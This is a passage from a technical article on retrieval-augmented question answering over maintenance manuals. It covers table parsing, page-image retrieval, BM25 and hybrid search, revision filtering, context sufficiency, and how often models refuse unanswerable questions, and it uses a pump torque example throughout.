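A parser that extracts only the words might produce "Serial number Mounting bolts (N·m) Cover bolts (N·m) Up to 1500 45 20 1501 and above 60". Nothing marks the end of a row, and later pumps seem to have no torque for their cover bolts. Headings that span several columns cause similar trouble. Sobhan and Haque describe a timetable where "Activity" stands above "Morning" and "Night". Without the borders, a language model cannot easily match entries to "Night".

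### Keeping the table together

A layout-aware parser locates the table on an image of the page, then works out its rows, columns and merged cells. It can write the result as HTML, which can record that one cell covers two rows. If the table is too long for one chunk, the program can repeat the column headings in each piece. It can also keep the title and any footnotes with the table because they are next to it on the page. The pump's lubrication note is further away, after the installation steps, so the program has to attach it by section rather than by distance.

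Rewriting table rows as sentences, as Sobhan and Haque do, makes each value searchable with its conditions, but it can introduce mistakes. One of their examples is a table of cable insulation with columns headed "k" and "tan δ". The language model copied the numbers correctly but described k as thermal conductivity. It is almost certainly the dielectric constant, because tan δ measures electrical losses and the table's k value of 2.3 is a typical dielectric constant for polyethylene. A question about thermal conductivity could therefore retrieve an electrical property.

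Sobhan and Haque's system indexes written descriptions of tables alongside the original text, and its reranker tends to rank the descriptions higher because they are clearer. A citation should therefore lead to the printed table rather than its description. Their comparison with an ordinary pipeline included only one question about a table, so the 17-point gain on table questions in the Turkish study is better evidence for careful table parsing.

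### Searching pictures of pages

A diagram has even less text to extract, and no chunking method did well on the Nigerian company's piping diagrams. Some systems therefore skip text extraction and search images of the pages.

ColPali, a 2024 model on which many later systems build, divides the image of each page into a grid of small patches. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, produces an embedding for every patch. When someone asks a question, the model also produces an embedding for each token of the question. The system compares each token with every patch on a page, keeps the highest similarity for that token, and adds up the results. This score is called MaxSim:

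MaxSim(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the embedding of token i in the question, and pⱼ is the embedding of patch j on the page. Suppose the question contains only the words "bolt" and "torque", and each of two pages has two patches, with these invented similarities.

| Page | Patch | "bolt" | "torque" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque table | Column headings | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Torque table | Values in N·m | 0.2 | 0.9 |
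| Removal procedure | Text of a step | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Removal procedure | Drawing | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The torque table scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and the removal procedure 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the table ranks first. If the system averaged the patches instead, the scores would be much closer, at 1.1 and 0.95. A real page has hundreds of patches, many of them blank or irrelevant, so averaging would dilute the useful ones further. Some versions, such as the one in *GARRET* (Jian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), divide the total by the number of tokens in the question, which does not change the order of the pages.

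MaxSim chooses the best patch for each token separately, so a page that shows the mounting bolts in a drawing and lists torques for hose fittings below it could score as highly as the page with the right table. The method also needs much more storage than ordinary dense retrieval. Jian and colleagues count 1,031 embeddings per page for ColPali, which would come to about 990,000 for the 961-page Cessna manual.

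### The Cessna 172 study

Ha and colleagues applied this method to the Cessna manual using ColQwen2, a variant of ColPali. The search returned five page images, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote an answer from them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the 400 test questions, 100 for each of four groups of chapters. The questions were divided equally among procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications. Experts and technicians reviewed them and revised any that seemed unrealistic.

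Overall recall@5 was 93.37 percent. (The paper's discussion gives 92.87, but the results by question type average 93.37.) Ha and colleagues also compared the answers to a sample of 100 questions, 25 of each type, with reference answers and measured an average semantic similarity of 87.20 percent.

| Question type | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | nDCG@5 | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.5% | 95.0% | 0.86 | 86.6% |
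| Diagrams | 47.3% | 84.0% | 0.70 | 86.6% |
| Cautions | 77.5% | 94.5% | 0.87 | 89.4% |
| Specifications | 77.5% | 100% | 0.90 | 86.3% |

Diagrams were the hardest to find, even though the system searched images. One question asked which figure showed the installation of the GRS 77, a unit that measures the aircraft's attitude and heading. The unit's name didn't appear in the drawing or in its title, "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation". The search returned pages of text about the GRS 77 instead. Page images preserve layout, but searching them can still depend heavily on the printed words.

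On a single processor core without a graphics card, the search took an average of 11.9 seconds and the answer another 5.0. GPT-4.1 cost about $9.10 per thousand questions, with answers about procedures costing slightly more because they were longer. The researchers used a high-end graphics processor to embed the manual, and a new revision would need to be embedded too.

A page is also a chunk, and page breaks can separate related text just as the boundaries of a fixed window can. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) describes a similar system that searched 279 pages of a Lycoming engine's maintenance manual and parts catalogue. When asked how to remove a cylinder, the system missed the part of the procedure that continued on the next page. Also giving the model the next page would be a simple remedy for such cases, but it would not have helped with the Cessna caution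 three pages after the start of its section.

The Lycoming study also required combining information from two documents. The instruction to remove a bolt is in the maintenance manual, but the bolt's size is only in the parts catalogue, and the two documents often use different names for their figures. Ha and Islam had to match much of the hardware by hand before their program could suggest tools. It suggested the right set for six of eight test questions.

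### Why a wrong torque can score highly

BERTScore, the similarity measure in the Cessna study, works much like MaxSim. It pairs each token in the reference answer with the most similar token in the system's answer and averages the similarities to get recall. It then does the same from the system's answer to the reference answer to get precision, and combines the two into an F1 score.

Suppose the reference is "Tighten the mounting bolts to 48 N·m" and the system answers "Tighten the mounting bolts to 60 N·m". Each sentence has seven tokens if every word, number and unit counts as one. If the six matching tokens have a similarity of 1, and 48 and 60 have a similarity of 0.8, recall and precision are both 6.8 / 7, or 0.97. The exact similarities would depend on the model, but numbers in the same position in otherwise identical sentences tend to have similar embeddings. A dangerous answer could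 therefore easily score higher than a correct but wordy one, such as the Cessna torque answer that scored 0.87.

The results by question type also suggest that the measure does not capture important errors. Recall@5 was 16 points lower for diagrams than for specifications, yet the similarity scores differed by only 0.3 points. Unrelated English sentences can score above 80 percent on the usual version of BERTScore, so a score of 87 percent does not mean 87 percent of the answers were right. For torques and similar values, a test should check the number, the unit and the conditions directly.

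### DesignQA and MCERF

DesignQA, a benchmark by Doris and colleagues, mostly scores answers more directly. Its 1,449 questions are based on the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a student competition to design and build a racing car, and on the designs of a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some questions ask for the text of a rule or a list of rules on a subject. Others include an engineering image and ask what a part is, whether it is visible, or whether a design complies with a rule.

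The original text search used chunks of 250 tokens and usually gave the model the 15 best matches. On questions that required quoting a rule word for word, GPT-4o scored 0.19 with those chunks and 0.88 with the whole rulebook in its prompt. Including the whole rulebook could cost up to 25 times as much.

In *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced text chunks with page images retrieved by ColPali and tested four variants of their system. One adds keyword retrieval, another produces five answers and has a second model reconcile them, and a third uses more reasoning. The fourth also enlarges sections of the question's image and describes them in words before answering.

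The table shows scores for GPT-5-mini on a scale from 0 to 1. For the first three types, the score measures overlap with a reference answer. For the last three, it is the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct.

| Question type | Task | No rulebook | Text chunks | Page images | Best version of MCERF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Quote a numbered rule | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.95, with keywords |
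| Compilation | List the rules on a subject | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.56, basic or five answers |
| Definition | Name a highlighted part | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64, with more reasoning |
| Presence | Say whether a part is visible | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85, with more reasoning |
| Dimension | Check a drawing against a rule | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82, with image description |
| Functional performance | Check test or simulation results | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94, with image description |

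MCERF's main result is an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for text search. Both averages use the best system for each question type. A fairer comparison uses GPT-5-mini and one method throughout, which gives averages of 0.75 with page images and 0.56 with text chunks. Most of that difference comes from questions that require quoting a rule, and without them the averages are 0.71 and 0.64.

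The large gain on quoting rules may not come from the images themselves. A rule number has little meaning for an embedding model to capture, and a 250-token chunk can split a rule that a page would usually contain in full. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues credit the preserved layout, but they did not test whole pages of extracted text or keyword retrieval alone, either of which might have closed much of the gap.

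Naming parts and judging whether they are visible depended mainly on the model's ability to interpret the question's image, since it scored nearly as well without the rulebook. In drawings, it often failed to find the component that the rule referred to, and in test results, it missed numbers in complex tables. Describing the images in words helped, but the increase from 0.75 to 0.94 on functional performance may represent only three questions, because all of MCERF's scores for that type are consistent with a set of 16.

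The researchers also tested two ways of choosing the method automatically. One program made a single choice for each question type and picked the best version every time, but the researchers had used their test results to decide which options to offer it. A more elaborate system of agents chose separately for each question and averaged 0.70, below the basic version's 0.75.

For a short document, skipping retrieval and giving the model the whole text is still a serious option. With GPT-4o, the averages across the six types were 0.54 for text chunks, 0.64 for page images and 0.72 for the whole rulebook. The rulebook is about 70,000 tokens long. At the same density, the Cessna manual would add roughly 480,000 tokens to every question.

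Results on DesignQA are also evidence against grading by similarity. On questions about dimensions, an older model, Claude 3 Opus, using text search, made the right decision 51 percent of the time, and its explanations had a similarity of 0.70 to the reference explanations. The version of MCERF that described images was right 82 percent of the time, but its explanations scored slightly lower, at 0.68.

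### A harder test on maintenance manuals

*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that includes real maintenance documents. One of its ten collections has 283 questions on 27 US Air Force technical orders and manuals, which total 5,244 pages. Some of the question writers saw the pages, while others, including a language model, worked only from summaries.

With English questions, one embedding model had an nDCG@10 of 0.46 on the extracted text of these manuals and 0.56 on the page images. Because both scores come from the same model, this is better evidence for images than the DesignQA result. However, a good text reranker can erase this advantage. With questions in six languages, reranking raised the text score from 0.38 to 0.53, while an image reranker raised the image score only from 0.50 to 0.51. If a manual's text extracts cleanly, improving the text search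 may be as effective as switching to images.

ColQwen2, the model from the Cessna study, scored 0.50 on English questions about the Air Force manuals, compared with 0.83 on the Cessna manual. The tests are not directly comparable because the Air Force collection is five times as large and the Cessna score counts only the first five results. Scores also depend on how the questions were written. Across all ten collections, the best model averaged 0.73 on questions people wrote while looking at the page, but 0.57 on questions they wrote with only a summary. The Cessna questions were written from the manual itself, so they were probably closer to the first, easier kind.

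Finding the right pages did not guarantee a correct answer. When Loison and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro all the correct Air Force pages, it answered 68 percent of questions correctly from images and 66 percent from text. Its accuracy from images fell to 57 percent when it used pages from the best image search. Newer models may do better.

A system's score also depends on the version of the benchmark. According to *NanoVDR* (2026), the best systems scored above 90 out of 100 on the first version of ViDoRe, but only 57 to 59 on the third.

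### Citing a page or a region

A mechanic who follows a citation to the right page still has much of the checking to do. For the pump, the mechanic has to find the torque table, choose the row for serial number 1620, follow it to the mounting bolts and notice the lubrication note. Marking the relevant region of the page could make this much faster, at least for readers who open the source.

A box can also be too small. If it surrounds only the number 60, it shows that the number is in the manual but not that it applies to these bolts or this pump. The answer of 48 N·m needs one box around the whole table and another around the note. The rest of the page should remain visible because it may contain a caution or the revision date.

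Vision-language models have been poor at drawing such boxes. Loison and colleagues gave two models candidate pages and asked them to answer questions and mark the evidence. They compared the marked areas with those chosen by people, using an F1 score equal to twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas. Human annotators scored 0.60 against one another, usually differing only in how tightly they drew boxes around the same content. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.065. The models marked nothing on about three fifths of the pages that people had marked.

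A parser can divide each page into regions in advance, so that the model doesn't have to draw boxes. Jian and colleagues use paragraphs, tables and figures as regions. Each region's embedding also reflects the rest of the page, and the search adds the region's score to the page's score, which helps to distinguish similar tables in different parts of a manual. On the Air Force manuals, their method's nDCG@10 for finding the right region was 0.42, compared with 0.37 for ColQwen2.5 on separately cropped regions and 0.32 for the best text search.

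Regions also reduced the material in the prompt. Across eight of the benchmark's collections, a small model answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly from five full pages found by ColQwen2.5, and 38.0 percent from 15 regions that covered half the area. With five regions, covering 16 percent of the area, it answered 35.8 percent. These accuracies are low, but their closeness suggests that a system can cite precise regions without losing much accuracy. For manuals, the region should include a table's headings and notes.

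Some page-image systems also display heatmaps, which color each patch of a page by its similarity to a word in the question. Ha and colleagues present these as a way to make the search transparent. A heatmap can show why a page ranked highly, for example because "torque" matched the heading of the torque table. But it might highlight the values for older and newer pumps equally, because both are torques. A wrong page can also have a convincing heatmap, because the search selected it for having patches similar to the question. In the Cessna system, the search model produces the heatmap, while GPT-4.1 separately uses the page images to write the answer. The heatmap therefore cannot show which part of the page GPT-4.1 used, or whether the page supports the answer.

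## Relevance, applicability and sufficiency: when the passage found does not answer the question

A retrieved passage is relevant if it is about the subject of the question, and applicable if it holds for the reader's machine, serial number and manual revision. The retrieved text as a whole is sufficient if it contains everything needed to answer the question. Ordinary search ranks passages by relevance alone.

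All the text in this table is relevant to the mechanic with pump 1620 and lubricated threads, because it gives a torque for the mounting bolts.

| Retrieved text | Applies to pump 1620? | Sufficient? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current row for pumps up to 1500 | No | No | 45 N·m |
| Superseded revision | No | No | 50 N·m |
| Current row for pumps from 1501 | Yes | No, the lubrication note is missing | 60 N·m |
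| Current row for pumps from 1501, and the note | Yes | Yes | 48 N·m |

A system can filter out outdated revisions of a manual, and sometimes the wrong table rows, before it searches. It can detect that a note is missing only after the search, by comparing the question with the retrieved passages.

### Why embeddings confuse part numbers and fault codes

Relevance is hard to judge when two passages differ mainly in a code. Suppose a manual describes fault codes E-1047 and E-1074 in almost the same words. An embedding model splits each code into tokens such as "E", "10" and "47", which mean little by themselves, and averaging the token embeddings dilutes the difference between the codes. If two 200-token chunks differ in one token and all their other token embeddings are equal, their averages differ by only 1/200 of the difference between those two tokens' embeddings. In a real model the surrounding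 text also affects each token's embedding, so this fraction is not exact, but a search for E-1047 can still easily rank the page for E-1074 first.

The geometry of embeddings makes this worse. Loghmani's *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) reviews research showing that many models place their embeddings in a narrow cone, so even unrelated passages often have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to 0.7. This leaves a smaller range of scores for telling similar passages apart. Loghmani did not test part numbers, but rules and manuals contain many similar passages. For example, *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation Method for Question Answering on Airworthiness Regulations* (2025) describes provisions on fire protection, voice recorders and seat belts that share a structure and style but cover different equipment.

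### Keyword search with BM25

Keyword retrieval treats E-1047 and E-1074 as different words. BM25 scores a chunk d for a question q by adding up a contribution from each word t in the question:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·|d|/L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length, and L is the average chunk length. N is the number of chunks in the index, and n is the number that contain the word. Common values for the constants k₁ and b are 1.2 and 0.75.

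The IDF term gives rare words more weight. In an index of 1,000 chunks, a word like "pressure" that occurs in 200 of them has a weight of 1.6, while a fault code that occurs in two has a weight of 6.0. The fraction limits how much repeating a word raises the score. In a chunk of average length, it equals 1 for one occurrence and only 1.8 for five. The |d|/L term lowers the scores of long chunks, which match more query words by chance.

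BM25 cannot match "E-1047" to a page that prints "E1047" unless the program standardises the spelling first, and it cannot match "washer" to "spacer". It also does not compare numbers, so a search for "1620" will not match the row for "1501 and above", even though the mechanic needs that row.

### Combining the two rankings

Hybrid search runs keyword and dense retrieval and merges the results. The scores themselves are on different scales, since BM25 has no fixed maximum and cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher introduced in 2009, avoids the problem by using only the ranks:

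RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d), summed over the rankings

The constant 60 is the usual choice. It keeps a single first place from outweighing good positions in both lists.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Dense rank | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current torque table | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
| Superseded revision | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 |
| General advice on tightening bolts | 5 | 1 | 1/65 + 1/61 = 0.0318 |
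| Lubrication note | 4 | 3 | 1/64 + 1/63 = 0.0315 |
| Removal procedure | 3 | 5 | 1/63 + 1/65 = 0.0313 |

In this invented example, the current table comes first even though neither search ranked it first. The superseded revision still comes second because it is just as relevant.

The study of airworthiness regulations measured the gain from each addition, using 4,688 test questions and a small language model from 2024. With plain dense retrieval, 42 percent of answers were correct. Dividing the rules by their structure and attaching chapter paths and regulation names raised this to 60 percent. Adding keyword search then raised it to 66 percent, and adding a reranker raised it to 70 percent. The largest gain came from information about where each rule belonged, but the researchers added the parts in one fixed order, so the later ones may seem less useful than they would on their own.

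### When the collection grows

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested how well retrieval methods perform as a collection grows. They used 500 questions and the documents of a fictional company, and built 28 collections ranging from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. Each collection contained the previous one and was about 25 percent larger. All of them included the documents needed for the answers and 326 traps, which were documents on the same subject as a needed document but with the wrong version, date or decision. Only the amount of other material changed.

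The same language model wrote all the answers. Each answer's score was the share of required facts it contained, or zero if it disagreed with the reference answer. The researchers tested BM25, dense retrieval, several methods that organise documents as a network of linked facts, and a language-model agent that explored the folders with simple file searches. The network methods scored below BM25 at every size they could handle.

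| Documents | Tokens | BM25 | Dense retrieval | File-searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 42,587 | 50 million | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 511,959 | 601 million | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

BM25 overtook the agent at about 10 million tokens. The agent had trouble finding documents, not reading them. On a sample of 150 questions in the largest collection, giving the agent BM25 as a search tool raised its score from 36.9 to 69.4. BM25 alone scored 54.8.

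BM25's lead over dense retrieval is less conclusive. The study used one small embedding model and long chunks of 1,200 tokens, without hybrid search or a reranker. Questions that repeat a document's exact terms also favour BM25, although it still led by 12 points in the smallest collection after the researchers reworded a sample of questions. Dense retrieval did better in Jo's test, largely because of typing errors. The two methods have different weaknesses, so hybrid search is the safer default for manuals.

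A single manual is also much smaller than these collections. The Cessna manual, at roughly 480,000 tokens, is less than a third the size of the smallest. The crossover at 10 million tokens matters more to a company that indexes its whole library, which also contains more old revisions and manuals for similar models that could be confused with one another.

### Filtering by model, serial number and revision

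A better ranking cannot reliably separate passages that differ only in applicability. A program can do it with a simple comparison, if each chunk carries the necessary metadata: the model, the first and last serial numbers, the revision and its status. For the mechanic's question, a chunk is eligible only if

model = this pump, and first serial ≤ 1620 ≤ last serial, and status = current

Adding the same information to the text before embedding it, as in the airworthiness study, is weaker. It helps distinguish chunks, but "up to 1500" and "1501 and above" will still have similar embeddings, so only a numerical comparison reliably puts 1620 in the second range.

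The filter should run before the search so that old revisions don't take up places in the results. If the files contain five revisions of the manual with almost identical torque tables, a search for the five best chunks might return all five versions of the table. If the program then discards the four old ones, the model receives only the current table, without the lubrication note.

Tables complicate filtering by serial number, because the pump's table has rows for two serial ranges. A chunk that keeps the table whole applies to all pumps, so it passes the filter with the wrong row included. The model then has to choose the right row, so the prompt should state the serial number. A system that also stores each row as a sentence can filter those sentences individually and then show the whole table as the source.

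A filter can also hide the right passage. If someone enters a serial range incorrectly, the search will never find the affected chunk, and the answer will not show the mistake. Chunks with missing metadata should probably stay in the results with a warning. When the mechanic does not give a serial number, the system can ask for it or list both values with their conditions. If the machine was modified after it was built, the filter also needs the machine's modification record.

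### Old revisions left in the index

If superseded revisions stay in the index, a search may return only the old page. Nothing in the prompt then contradicts that page, so the model will probably give the old value, 50 N·m, and accurately cite the page it came from. If the search returns both the old and current pages, the model has to detect the conflict and determine which page is current.

Models often miss such conflicts. For *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models business questions with retrieved documents, and 309 of the test cases contained contradictory statements. DeepSeek-R1 did best, recognising the conflict in 44 percent of these cases, compared with 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 percent for GPT-4.1. All 13 models did better on cases whose instructions included rules for handling evidence, such as reporting conflicts. The researchers did not assign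 those instructions at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gain. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and may do better, but removing the old page is more reliable than counting on a model to notice the conflict.

Companies that still need old revisions, for example to investigate past work, can keep them in a separate archive that the system searches only on request. Any table descriptions, sentences generated from table rows and page images made from an old revision have to move with it, or outdated torque values will stay in the main index.

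### The Sufficient Context study

Even current, applicable passages may not contain the whole answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure this separately from relevance. It defines context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that context, and as insufficient if the context is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Applying this test does not require knowing the right answer, so a system can run it on live questions.

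*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevance and sufficiency with a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "404" web error its name. A passage explaining that the error means a missing page is highly relevant but insufficient, because it does not name the laboratory.

Context can be sufficient under the definition and still be wrong. A superseded page that lists 50 N·m for all pumps could pass a sufficiency check, because 50 N·m is a plausible answer given that page. The check therefore cannot replace a revision filter.

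It can also miss a gap when neither the question nor the passage contains any sign of it. The mechanic mentioned lubricated threads, so a careful check might show that the torque table does not cover them. If the mechanic had asked only for the torque, the table would seem complete. A reference beside the value, such as "see note 3", would help if the parser and the chunking method kept it.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with 93 percent of the labels. The researchers then used it to label three standard question sets. In one, which requires combining facts from several passages, 55 percent of the questions lacked sufficient context.

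They also measured how models answered the 115 hand-labelled questions, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: refused | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: refused | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
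| Gemma 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

With so few questions, one answer changes a figure by about 2 points, and all these models date from 2024. Still, sufficient context did not prevent errors, and without it, every model gave wrong answers to at least 15 percent of the questions. The airworthiness study includes an error made despite sufficient context. Its system found the rule limiting cabin pressure altitude to 8,000 feet, but the model ignored the condition "under normal operating conditions" and misjudged the statement it was asked about.

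Models also gave some correct answers from insufficient context by guessing, inferring a missing step or using parametric memory. On the larger question sets, this happened often enough that refusing whenever context was insufficient would have lost many correct answers. For a manual, that loss may be acceptable, because a torque value the model recalled from memory might be right for some pump, but the mechanic could not trace it to the current revision.

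Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate. A simple statistical model used both to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and the system refused to answer when the risk exceeded a chosen limit. In some settings this raised accuracy among the answered questions by up to 10 percent over using confidence alone. Training a small model on examples that ended in "I don't know" worked less well. On one question set, its share of wrong answers rose from 59 to about 75 percent, and it refused less often.

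### Why a near miss can lead to an answer

A partly relevant passage contains much of what a plausible answer needs. If a question is about a bolt that a torque table doesn't list, the table still supplies the right unit, a realistic range and values for similar bolts. Using one of those values may be the easiest way for a language model to continue. A prompt that asks for an answer with citations makes this more likely, since the model can cite the table.

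Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10 percent of questions with no retrieved text and 66 percent with insufficient text. The second figure covers only questions for which retrieval returned insufficient text. Those questions may have been harder, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer 84 percent of the time without retrieval and 52 percent with it. Some of that decrease is desirable, because retrieval made more questions answerable.

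A newer study, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), separates these effects by including questions that its documents cannot answer. The documents are a March 2025 snapshot of a wiki about the video game Minecraft. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 can be answered from the snapshot and 300 are about things the wiki added later. The study tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, in 40 configurations.

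One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armor but not copper, which did not yet exist. Gemma 4 31B responded that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and gave zero protection, and it provided the value for gold armor instead.

A system that relies on an outdated manual is particularly at risk of denying that something exists. If a new revision adds a fault code and the company has not yet indexed that revision, the system should reply that it found no entry for the code, because it has no grounds for calling the code invalid. With a single search, 14 percent of the responses to unanswerable questions from Thakur and colleagues were unsupported denials of this kind.

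In this test, retrieval raised the average rate of correct refusals from 17 percent to 56 percent with five retrieved passages. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, but without retrieval these models guessed at most unanswerable questions, so their refusal rate had little room to fall. Passages that covered every kind of armor except copper may have made it easier to detect that the answer was missing.

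Letting models request up to two further searches then undid part of the gain. Correct refusals fell to 46 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. Adding query rewriting and a reranker to hybrid search also lowered correct refusals in all 12 models tested. A better search returns passages that are closer to the question but still don't answer it, and models may be more likely to use them. A team that adds a reranker should therefore measure refusals again as well as accuracy.

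Repeated search can still help when the answer is spread across several places. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one component compares a draft answer with the retrieved text, lists what is missing and searches for it. For the pump, it might find the table, detect that lubrication is not covered, and search for "lubricated threads". Google reports 90 percent accuracy on 824 questions that require several facts, but that result does not measure what happens when the missing fact is in none of the documents. Thakur and colleagues' prompt asked models whether the context was sufficient but not whether they should answer at all, so a separate decision about whether to answer, made after the last search, might reduce the problem.

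### How often models refuse when they should

In Thakur and colleagues' test, correct refusal rates ranged from 13 to 88 percent with a single search. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at refusing.

Miao and colleagues found lower refusal rates. In 227 cases where the documents lacked the necessary information, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, refused only 43 percent of the time, and the weakest refused 7 percent of the time. These were open-ended business requests with many instructions about format and style, which may have distracted the models. Instructions on handling evidence helped much less with refusals than with conflicts, and only two of the 13 models improved significantly.

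*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports better results. Three open models told to reply "No answer" when evidence was missing had F1 scores above 0.88 for separating answerable from unanswerable questions. However, F1 depends on which of these two classes it is calculated for. One result pairs an F1 of 0.896 with an accuracy of 0.832. If that F1 describes a single class, the model correctly classified about 72 percent of all questions as belonging to that class and 11 percent as belonging to the other, and misclassified 17 percent. A high score could therefore mostly reflect answerable questions that the model was right to answer.

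Two separate rates are easier to interpret, and *RefusalBench* (2025) uses both. The false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that the system refuses, and the missed refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers. A system that refuses everything has a missed refusal rate of zero and a false refusal rate of 100 percent.

To measure missed refusals on a company's own manuals, a team needs questions that the documents cannot answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) proposes planting questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the collection. Any attempt to answer one counts as a failure, even if the answer is correct, because it must have come from parametric memory. A team can also take an answerable question and remove the passage needed to answer it. If the team deletes the lubrication note from a test copy of the index, the correct response to the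 mechanic changes from 48 N·m to a statement that the indexed text does not give the effect of lubrication.

The test needs enough unanswerable questions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* used 18, with three attempts at each. A system that wrongly answers 15 percent of such questions would still have about a 5 percent chance of refusing all 18 on a single pass. Repeating the same questions adds less information than writing new ones.

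### Wrong answers against needless refusals

Suppose mechanics ask 100 questions, of which the manual can answer 80. The estimates below use the rates Thakur and colleagues measured with one search and no extended reasoning. The counts are approximate because the accuracy scores include half credit for partly correct answers.

| Outcome | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
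| Answerable, answered correctly | 56 | 45 | 62 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Answerable, needlessly refused | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| Unanswerable, refused | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Unanswerable, answered or denied | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| **Total wrong** | **24** | **20** | **30** |

Gemma attempted 95.7 percent of the answerable questions, which works out to 76.6 of the 80. It answered 72.6 percent of those correctly, or about 56. It refused 83.3 percent of the 20 unanswerable questions, or about 17.

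Qwen gives the most correct answers and the most wrong ones. Gemini gives four fewer wrong answers than Gemma but refuses 14 more questions that it should answer. About 30 percent of the answers from both Gemini and Gemma are wrong, so Gemini's extra refusals do not make its answers more reliable. It refuses questions it would have answered correctly about as readily as those it would have got wrong.

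Choosing between these systems requires judging how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −k, Qwen has the highest total when k is below about 1, and Gemma when k is between about 1 and 2.3. Above 2.3, all three totals are negative, so refusing every question would score better.

The same scoring gives a rule for a single answer. If the probability that it is correct is p, its expected score is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when

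p > k / (k + 1)

If one wrong torque value is as bad as nine correct answers are good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. This rule needs a reliable estimate of p, the probability that the answer is right, which is why Joren and colleagues combined two signals. The right value of k, the penalty for a wrong answer, also depends on the question and on how the answer is used. A wrong torque value wastes a minute if the mechanic checks it against the table, but could damage the pump if nobody checks it.

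Pushing a model to refuse unanswerable questions can also make it refuse many answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained to avoid unsupported answers. It refused 89 percent of unanswerable questions, compared with 36 percent for the model it was based on, but attempted only 44 percent of the answerable ones. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026), which evaluates an assistant for brain recordings, suggests that extra restrictions in the prompt can also push a model from conditional answers towards refusal. The many cautions in manuals may have a similar effect, so a test should include ordinary questions whose pages contain them.

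A refusal can still include useful information. If the search finds the torque table but not the lubrication note, a useful response would be "The current table gives 60 N·m for pump 1620. I found nothing on lubricated threads." It can also link to the table, as Jo's page-finding system would, so the mechanic can look for the note nearby.

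## Support: whether the cited passage establishes the claim

A passage supports a claim if, read in context, it establishes the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses a practical test taken from earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues. The claim passes if an ordinary reader who knows the question and the rest of the answer would agree with the sentence "According to the cited pages, [claim]."

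The test only compares a claim with a text, so a false claim passes if the text contains the same error. It also ignores how the model reached the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may answer from parametric memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree, and that citation is still correct.

Support comes in degrees. In these examples, the mechanic has asked about pump 1620 with dry threads.

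| Grade | Claim | Cited passage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
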